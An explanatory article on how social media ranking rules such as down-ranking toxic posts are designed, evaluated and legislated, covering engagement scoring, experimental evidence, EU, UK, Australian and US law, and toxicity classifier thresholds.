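# Regulating social media feeds to reduce harmful content: how down-ranking rules are designed, predicted and tested

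## How ranked feeds work and where a rule can intervene

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each uses software called a recommender system to choose which posts a user sees and in what order. On most large platforms, this system uses personalised ranking, which orders posts by predictions about each user, based on their past behaviour. It mainly predicts engagement, meaning measurable use of the platform, such as time spent, posts viewed, likes, shares and advertisements seen.

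Critics argue that ranked feeds show too much harmful material, such as insults and hatred, and governments have begun to regulate them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Some rules require platforms to show harmful posts less, often by down-ranking them, which means moving them lower in the feed without removing them. People who design such rules have to consider that platforms earn their money from engagement and that users may go elsewhere for what the feed no longer shows them.

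### From millions of posts to one feed

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code of its main feed with a description of each step. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts by accounts the user doesn't follow that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. Platforms usually gather a few hundred candidate posts, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan's guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They make this rough first cut because careful predictions about every post would take too long.

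Next, X's model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each candidate post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The estimates draw on the user's history and are based roughly on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions work in aggregate, over many users and posts, but individual predictions are not very good. According to the same guide, users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%.

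The system then combines the probabilities into one number:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post that a certain user will like with probability 0.10, reply to with probability 0.03 and report with probability 0.001 scores 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35. The reply contributes most of the score, even though the user is three times as likely to like the post. In its description, X confirms that blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights but gives no values. In 2023, Twitter published its weights, which included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted for as much as 27 likes. Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

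After adjusting some scores, for example by lowering those of posts from an author who appears repeatedly, the system sorts the candidates and keeps those at the top. X then runs one more check to remove spam, gore and deleted posts.

Platforms have wider aims than getting the next click, such as keeping users into the next year. But software can't use those aims to choose among 300 posts immediately, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post shown. Engagement is also close to what platforms sell. Session length and return visits measure attention, and the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that advertisers pay for attention.

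### Does engagement ranking favour toxic posts?

Researchers usually identify toxic posts with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. A post counts as toxic if its score passes the threshold set by the study or rule.

Distrust of engagement ranking starts with its scoring formula, in which a reply adds the same amount whether it contains thanks or abuse. A post that infuriates people can therefore outscore one that pleases them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), a theoretical paper, points out that creators can make a tweet more sensational by changing a few words, while producing better content may require slow fact-checking. If both bring retweets, creators have reason to choose the easier option.

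From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reporting on leaked company documents, relates that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook later set the weight of "angry" to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change. Reason (2021) objected that "love" had also been given extra weight, and that users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". This is a fair objection to the claim that Facebook singled out rage for promotion, but it does not undermine the result of the later change.

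*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a similar bias in an outside experiment on Twitter. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated both sets.

| Political tweets that, in readers' judgement... | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
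|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| expressed hostility to the opposing political group | 46% | 38% |

The two feeds drew on different pools of posts, because the chronological one showed only accounts the user followed. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from which posts were candidates rather than how they were ordered. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which compared the same two kinds of feed account by account, suggests that provocateurs and influencers gained most from the engagement feed, though this is an impression from lists of the biggest gainers. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and a reward for engagement together increased consumption of ideologically extreme content.

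*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), however, found almost no link between several mechanisms of hostility in posts and the engagement those posts received, after adjusting for platform, period, the author's usual engagement and the other mechanisms present. The standardised coefficients averaged 0.019 in absolute size and the largest was 0.067, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly. But if hostile accounts get more engagement on all their posts, adjusting for the author's usual engagement attributes that advantage to the author rather than to the hostility.

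A rival view is that the feed mostly reflects what users already want. Kalra (2025) models this in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, a study of a TikTok-like platform in India. Each user has a fixed taste p, the share of toxic posts she prefers, and the platform chooses q, the share it shows her. The further q is from p, in either direction, the fewer posts she views, so a platform that wants to maximize views sets q = p. It would lose views if it showed users more toxic posts than they prefer, or if a rule forced q below p.

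The two views predict different effects on engagement. If ranking adds more toxic posts than users want, a platform can remove the surplus with little loss of engagement, as Facebook seems to have done with the "angry" reaction. If the feed already matches what users want (q = p), every reduction lowers engagement. Part of the disagreement is about what "want" means. Kalra infers users' tastes from their behaviour, but a person can reliably reply to posts she would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues asked users directly. Their users rated the political tweets in the engagement feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, though they slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute guide, rejects the choice between blaming users and blaming algorithms, because each shapes the other. He notes that American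 politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

### The points at which a rule can act

| Intervention | What the platform does | What becomes of a toxic post |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the post | Nobody can see it |
| Filtering | Keeps the post out of a user's feed | It stays on the platform, where people can still find it |
| Down-ranking | Lowers the post's score | It stays in the feed, further down |
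| Changing the weights | Counts some reactions for less | It sinks if it depended on those reactions |
| Switching off personalisation | Orders posts by time or at random | Its place no longer depends on predictions about the viewer |
| Mixing in random posts | Fills part of the feed at random | It may give way to a random post, or arrive as one |
| User choice | Offers several feeds, or tools to build one | It depends on the feed the user picks |

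Removal and filtering need a yes-or-no decision about each post. Down-ranking can use the whole range of the toxicity score. A simple version multiplies the engagement score by a penalty:

New score = score × (1 − k × toxicity score)

Here k sets the strength of the rule, from 0 (no effect) to 1. For example, post A might have a score of 10 and a toxicity score of 0.9, and post B a score of 6 and a toxicity score of 0.05.

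| Strength k | Post A | Post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 0.3 | 10 × (1 − 0.27) = 7.3 | 6 × (1 − 0.015) = 5.91 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 × (1 − 0.45) = 5.5 | 6 × (1 − 0.025) = 5.85 | B |

The order flips when k reaches about 0.46. Below that, the platform can truthfully report that it penalises toxic posts even though this user's feed is unchanged.

Facebook had a larger version of this problem. It could halve the score of a post it judged bad, which was enough for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after halving. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, as Nieman Lab reports. Even k = 1 would leave such a post, at a toxicity of 0.9, with a score of 100 million. A rule about positions, such as one that bars toxic posts from the first 20, avoids this. The multiplier also fails if negative weights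 pull a score below zero, because halving a negative number raises it.

Moving a toxic post lower in the feed reduces a user's exposure (the number or share of toxic posts they are shown) only if the user stops scrolling before reaching it. Users often do stop early. Instagram reported that in 2016 they saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds. Where posts spread by resharing, a slightly larger penalty can also have a much larger effect. In a simulation in Narayanan's guide, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. He presents the figures as an illustration, but they show why a regulator cannot assume that doubling the penalty will double its effect.

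A rule might instead require platforms to include a penalty for harm in the objective their ranking system maximises. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a penalty can leave the feed unchanged. In its model, the platform has already filtered all harmful items out of its recommendations, so users encounter them only when they ignore the recommendations and look elsewhere. The platform maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm. If users' tastes are fixed, the best policy for every λ is to show the highest-scoring items, because a user who clicks on a recommended item doesn't look elsewhere, where they might find harmful content. The penalty changes the feed only when the platform takes into account that recommendations also shift tastes.

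Part of the appeal of switching off personalisation is that it doesn't require a definition of a toxic post. The platform that worked with Kalra would not single out toxic posts, for fear of seeming partisan or hostile to free speech, but it agreed to replace the numbers that represent a user's tastes with random ones. Switching off personalisation also reduces engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) cites a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed, who received about 38% fewer impressions a day, and a 2020 Meta trial of partly chronological feeds, in which time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

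Mixing in random posts is a milder version of the same thing, and some platforms already do it to learn what users like. It moves everyone's feed towards the average, so people who used to see very few toxic posts see more of them.

User choice can range from a simple switch to feeds that people build themselves, as in *Bonsai*. Ranking by what people choose may also cause problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but almost all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed.

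### Finding out what a rule changed

A rule reduced exposure if users saw less harmful content under it than they would have seen over the same weeks without it. What they would have seen without the rule is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The obvious substitute is what they saw before the rule began.

Comparing users' activity before and after a feed change can badly overstate the change's effect, as Kalra's data show. Users viewed an average of 777 posts in December 2022. The following February, some of them began to receive random posts instead of personalised ones, and over the next month they viewed about 211, a fall of 73%. But the average also fell from 777 to 247 among users whose feeds had not changed. The new feed accounts only for the gap between 247 and 211, or 14%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the December average as 1,087, which would make the before-and-after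 fall even larger.) Part of the general decline probably occurred because Kalra kept only users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December, and people picked for a busy month tend to be less busy later.

Outside events can also distort a before-and-after comparison of a feed rule. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model of Italian Twitter that describes each month's retweets using those of the month before. Between 2018 and 2022, the model did better than assuming that every month repeats the last, except in March 2020, when COVID-19 broke out in Italy. If a new feed rule had started that month, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the epidemic's effects to the rule.

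A randomised experiment deals with both problems. Researchers randomly assign users either to the changed feed or to a control group that keeps the old one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, and both groups live through the same news. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the changed feed caused the difference. Platforms routinely run such trials, called A/B tests, but Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolicySim* that real users bear any harm before the test reveals it.

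Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran their experiment during the 2024 American presidential election, when a before-and-after comparison would have been nearly useless. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to a control group of 2,729 or to one of five altered feeds. One of these feeds, with 1,400 users, moved toxic posts down and "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion or curiosity, up. Comparing this group with the control group measures the combined effect of both changes. The effect of down-ranking is better isolated by comparing it with another 1,312 users, whose feeds only moved bridging posts up.

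## Choosing what the rule should require

Few laws specify how a platform must rank posts. Those in force or under debate mostly take one of four forms, and each form leaves different decisions to the platform.

| Form of rule | Example | What the platform must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess and reduce risks | EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Study the harm its feed may cause and take effective measures against it | Which measures to take, and how strong to make them |
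| Duty to shield children from named content | UK Online Safety Act | Keep some kinds of post out of children's feeds and move others down | How to detect such posts, and how far down to move them |
| Right to another feed | EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38; Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Let users turn personalised recommendations off | How good the alternative feed is |
| Liability for recommendations | US lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and YouTube | Pay damages if a court holds it responsible for an injury | Everything, at its own risk |

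### A duty to assess and reduce risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal posts and harm to minors, public health and users' wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing their recommender systems. Neither article limits exposure to harmful content or requires down-ranking.

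Lawmakers who choose this form predict that a company forced to study the harm its feed does will reduce that harm, even if that lowers engagement somewhat. The company knows its system better than any regulator does, so it can look for the cheapest fix. But it also writes the assessment, and it gains from concluding that the risk is small.

The main test of the prediction so far is a case against TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached both articles through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the alleged mechanism. When a user watches or likes a video about, say, weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends similar videos. If the user watches those, the system has more signs of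 interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission argues that such repetition can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Officials gave the example of "what I eat in a day" videos, which they said are harmless individually but damaging when a user sees hundreds or thousands in a row. A rule that scores each post separately would miss this harm, because every video could pass. To catch it, a regulator has to look at how much of a user's feed a single theme takes up.

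The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and that its countermeasures do not work. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok assessed the rabbit-hole risk in its report for 2025. TikTok rated the broad category "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at "Medium-High" before countermeasures and "Medium" after. It disclosed little about what users saw after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos followed or whether they became more extreme.

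TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid showing similar videos in a row on themes that may become a problem when repeated. To justify the "Medium" rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removal figures cannot show whether dispersion works, because it deals with videos that break no rule and stay up. The Commission judged that dispersion does not reduce repetition enough. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button may not change what users see, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time.

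TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin, citing Bloomberg's reporting on an internal review, writes that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. The Commission's own evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests.

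Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists the changes that the Commission wants:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Dropping viewing time means setting its weight in the scoring formula to zero. This would help people who linger on distressing videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for someone with an eating disorder who likes weight-loss videos and follows their creators, because the formula would still count those deliberate choices.

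A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. The findings are not final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether TikTok broke the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, notes that such proceedings have no fixed deadlines. This one began in February 2024 and has produced two other preliminary findings this year. In February the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it said that TikTok should stop recommending videos by minors to other users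 through the For You feed.

If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission counted all of that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. The Commission's past fines have been far lower, and it says it would rather fix the problem than punish the company. A company that saw a 20% chance of the maximum fine would expect to lose 0.20 × 6% = 1.2% of one year's turnover. If lost engagement from changing the feed would cost more than that each year, the threat of a fine alone would not make the change worthwhile.

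The Commission wants to write part of its remedy into law for children. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. A platform that gave stated preferences 1% of the weight in its formula would no longer be relying "solely" on engagement, but its feeds would hardly change. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

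### A duty to keep named content out of children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is more specific, because it lists the kinds of content that platforms must protect under-18s from. Platforms must use proportionate systems to prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in age groups at risk of harm from other listed content, including bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts, and abuse or hatred aimed at people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

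Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, set out measures for meeting these duties in its children's codes, which took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, a platform whose recommender system poses a medium or high risk of showing such material should filter posts of the most serious kinds out of children's feeds and down-rank posts on the longer list. The codes also call for "highly effective" age checks, since a platform can't filter children's feeds without knowing which users are children. A platform may use other measures if it can show that they meet the duties in the Act. Platforms also choose their own classifiers, and the codes don't specify how many places a post about a dangerous stunt should fall.

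Other jurisdictions have similar duties. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, passed on 25 November 2026, requires stronger protection for under-18s against pornography and content about suicide and eating disorders (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). In the EU, Article 28 of the DSA requires, in general terms, a high level of safety for minors. The Commission's guidelines on that article run to more than 60 pages and suggest adapting recommender systems to reduce children's exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

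Rules of this kind assume that a child who is not shown a harmful post will mostly not see it. That is plausible for children who come across such posts by accident, but less so for those who look for them, as users do in the model by Chee and colleagues, because a filtered post stays on the platform and may also be on other platforms.

The rules also assume that platforms can recognise the named content without hiding much else. Suppose children could be shown 1,000 posts about eating disorders, of which 100 encourage the disorders and 900 describe recovery or offer help. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others would hide 90 harmful posts and 90 harmless ones. If a regulator penalises the platform only for harmful posts that get through, the platform has reason to flag more posts, even if that hides more of the helpful ones.

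Bans on younger users may shrink the group that these rules protect. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, names the UK as one of the countries moving to keep under-16s off social media. On platforms covered by such a ban, filtering would mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds and any younger children who got past the age checks.

### A right to another feed

Lawmakers can also require platforms to give users alternatives to the ranked feed, without changing how that feed ranks posts. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.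 This option need not be chronological, so a platform could show everyone in a country the same popular posts. The platform may also keep the profiled feed as the default.

The way a platform presents the choice of feed can make that choice nearly useless. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court, in interim proceedings, ordered Meta to preserve users' choice.

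Australia's version began as a proposal, described in the Prime Minister's media release *My feed, My Way* (8 September 2026). Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they followed. The law firm Mallesons noted that the draft bill did not directly mention this scheme. The government apparently meant to introduce it through the communications minister's power to require "user empowerment tools".

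The Act that Parliament passed in November includes such tools. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that platforms will have to let users opt out of recommendation algorithms. A late deal with the Greens raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue.

The main argument over the design was about the default. Under the September draft, the algorithmic feed would stay on until a user turned it off. The Nightly's *Anika Wells says algorithm won’t be ‘opt-in’ default* reports that the Greens and safety advocates wanted it off until a user turned it on. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) says most experts agreed with them. Both versions offer the same two feeds, but the default decides which one people see if they ignore the notification, and these people may be the majority.

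An opt-out rule relies on the prediction that people harmed by the feed will leave it. If 5% of users switched to a feed that halved their exposure to toxic posts, total exposure would fall by only 2.5%, assuming those users had started with average exposure. The reduction would be smaller if the people who switched mostly disliked toxic posts and already saw few of them. In Kalra's model, the platform gives each user the share of toxic posts she prefers, so the heaviest consumers have the least reason to switch. Vulnerable users in rabbit holes may also be unlikely to switch, since the Commission's complaint is that they keep watching.

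### Liability for recommendations

In the United States, most of the pressure to change feeds comes from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The statute does not mention recommender systems, so courts have to decide whether recommending a post is part of publishing another person's words or the platform's own conduct.

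The Supreme Court took up that question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without answering it. Two federal appeals courts have since reached opposite results. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the For You feed had shown her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not block the claim. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging and ranking posts is part of publishing them and that Section 230 barred her suit.

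The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, gives platforms a further defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own content standards. It expressly did not address feeds that respond solely to how users behave. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit used this reasoning against TikTok, concluding that if the feed is the company's own expression, it is not merely someone else's words. A company that stresses its editorial judgement to gain First Amendment protection may therefore weaken its Section 230 defence, at least in that circuit.

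Many plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design rather than any post, and this has begun to work. Information Age reports that a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 for designing platforms that are dangerous to young people, and that Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle legal action by several states. Neither outcome binds other courts on the meaning of Section 230. Australia's new Act, by contrast, expressly gives social media users a right to sue.

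Liability sets no requirements in advance, but its supporters predict that companies will make their feeds safer to avoid paying damages, as carmakers do. Companies are most likely to do this when one person suffers a grave injury that can be traced to the feed, as the mother in *Anderson* tried to show. They are much less likely to do it for ordinary toxic posts, which may harm millions of readers slightly but give none of them a case worth bringing. Companies might also respond to lawsuits by hiding whole subjects, including discussions that help people.

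### Do design rules avoid the free-speech objection?

One objection to rules that name harmful content is that most toxic posts are lawful, so a rule against showing them lets the state influence which lawful opinions people see. Even if the rule doesn't order any removals, a platform facing large fines will hide borderline posts to be safe. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the US ambassador's warning that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and heavy penalties "will push platforms to censor lawful speech". Australia's opposition leader called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The eating-disorder example shows how a rule can restrict lawful speech without anyone intending it.

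A common reply is to regulate the feed's design rather than its content. A law might forbid platforms from using viewing time to rank posts, or require a feed without profiling, and no official would have to judge a post. InDaily's *Aussies given chance to opt-out of tech giant algorithms* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defending Australia's opt-out in similar terms: "This is not about giving government control. It's about giving people control." Becker (2025) argues in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* that the law could let independent researchers audit how platforms rank posts "without prescribing specific algorithmic outputs", though he also wants platforms to redesign features that encourage hostility.

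A rule that doesn't mention specific content still changes which posts people see. Suppose a platform gives a video 0.05 points for each second it expects the user to watch, plus 10 points multiplied by the probability of a like.

| Video | Expected viewing | Probability of a like | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sad monologue | 60 seconds | 0.02 | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 0.2 |
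| A cooking joke | 10 seconds | 0.10 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 |

When the ranking ignores viewing time, the joke ranks above the monologue, as the rule's designers hoped. But a long investigation into a minister's finances, which people watch closely and seldom like, would also drop in the ranking. Like this rule, Facebook's decision to stop counting "angry" reactions didn't specify any kind of content, yet it changed how much misinformation users saw.

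In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a rule can count as neutral even if it burdens some messages more than others, provided that its purpose has nothing to do with content. Neutral rules face a milder test than rules aimed at content, which courts usually strike down. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court added that a rule with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. That would be a problem for the Commission's case against TikTok, because the changes it seeks don't mention any subject but its reasons for them concern videos on sadness, isolation and body image. An American legislature could more easily defend such changes if it objected to compulsive use, whatever people were watching.

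California's law on "addictive feeds" for minors has already faced such a challenge. It restricts feeds that use information about a minor to recommend posts, unless a parent consents. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit declined to block these restrictions as a whole, partly because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on how the platform uses it. But it did block a provision that would, by default, have kept minors from seeing the number of likes on posts. The court treated that provision as a rule about content, even though hiding like counts is a design change that applies to every post.

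The reply is therefore only partly right. Design rules spare officials from judging individual posts, and a government would find it harder to turn a ban on ranking by viewing time against its critics than a ban on "harmful" opinions. But design rules are also less precise. Lawmakers can't know which posts will rank lower until someone has measured the new feed, and some of the toxic posts they had in mind may stay where they were.

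## Deciding which posts count as harmful

Platforms that are required to show fewer harmful posts need a way to recognise them, as does anyone measuring what a design rule has changed. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, far too many for people to check one by one. Platforms and researchers therefore use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories.

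### From human ratings to a score

Researchers have mostly used Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. The most used open-source alternative is Detoxify, which the company Unitary trained on comments that Jigsaw published with human ratings.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program learns to score posts for toxicity. Several people read each comment and rate it "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "I'm not sure". If three out of ten consider it toxic, the comment gets a label of 0.3. During training, the program predicts each comment's label and adjusts itself slightly to bring its predictions closer to the labels. It gradually learns which words and combinations of words go with high labels, and can then score posts that no rater has seen.

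On this account, a score of 0.3 means that about three in ten raters would call the post toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that raters disagree about.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, doubt that a Perspective score can be read as the probability that a post is toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the company scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on any real platform. Suppose that in such a dataset, comments scoring 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. A platform where 7% of posts are toxic has about 13 harmless posts for each toxic one, so posts scoring 0.9 there would include nine toxic ones for every 13 harmless ones. Such a post would have only about a 40% chance of being toxic.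 The scores can still rank posts sensibly, but estimating the chance that a post is toxic also requires knowing how common toxic posts are on the platform.

Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. As a result, Perspective also learned to give high scores to rude comments that drive nobody away.

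### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A threshold turns the score into a decision, and the classifier can then make two kinds of error: it can flag a harmless post or miss a toxic one. Three measures describe how often this happens:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are toxic.
- **Recall** is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags.
- **The F1 score** combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

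As an invented example, suppose 70 of 1,000 posts are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of them (56 posts) but wrongly flags 5% of the other 930 (about 46 posts). Only about 55% of the roughly 102 flagged posts are toxic, even though the classifier correctly leaves 95% of harmless posts unflagged, because harmless posts far outnumber toxic ones.

The middle row of this table shows the same example, and the other two rows show what a lower or higher threshold might do.

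| Threshold | Toxic posts caught | Toxic posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 7 | 140 | 31% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Middle | 56 | 14 | 46 | 55% | 80% | 0.65 |
| High | 42 | 28 | 9 | 82% | 60% | 0.69 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high wrongly flags 37 fewer harmless posts but misses 14 more toxic ones. The high threshold has the better F1 score, but a regulator who thinks missing a toxic post is much worse than hiding a harmless one might reasonably choose a lower threshold. The choice also depends on what happens to flagged posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who only hid posts from the reader, note that a platform planning to delete posts or block the users who wrote them would need a stricter criterion.

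Precision falls as the target gets rarer. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in several languages for Tonneau and colleagues, who found that only 0.29% were hateful. No classifier threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The classifiers did rank hateful tweets near the top, and about half of them were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a batch of 100,000 tweets, the 3,200 with the highest scores would include roughly 145 hateful ones. A platform that hid all 3,200 would hide about 21 other tweets for every hateful one. But people who reviewed those 3,200 would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as people who read tweets at random, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what human moderators look at first.

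### The thresholds that researchers chose

For the Indian experiment, Kalra used Perspective to score Hindi posts and counted any post above 0.2 as toxic. To choose this threshold, Kalra compared the scores with the judgements of Hindi-reading students. The F1 score was highest at a threshold of 0.3, where it was 0.46, compared with 0.32 at 0.1, 0.39 at 0.2 and 0.34 at 0.35. Kalra chose 0.2 over 0.3 because toxic posts are rare and a higher threshold would have missed more of them. All four F1 scores are low, perhaps partly because the students marked posts as hateful, while Perspective scores rudeness in general.

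The threshold for counting a post as toxic affects the results. At a threshold of 0.2, toxic posts made up 7.4% of what users with the ordinary feed viewed, compared with 3.0% at 0.3 and 0.3% at 0.4. Switching off personalisation lowered the toxic share by 0.6 percentage points at the 0.2 threshold and by 0.14 at the 0.3 threshold, but raised it by 0.03 at the 0.4 threshold. Kalra describes the results as consistent across thresholds, which is true of 0.2 and 0.3 but not of 0.4.

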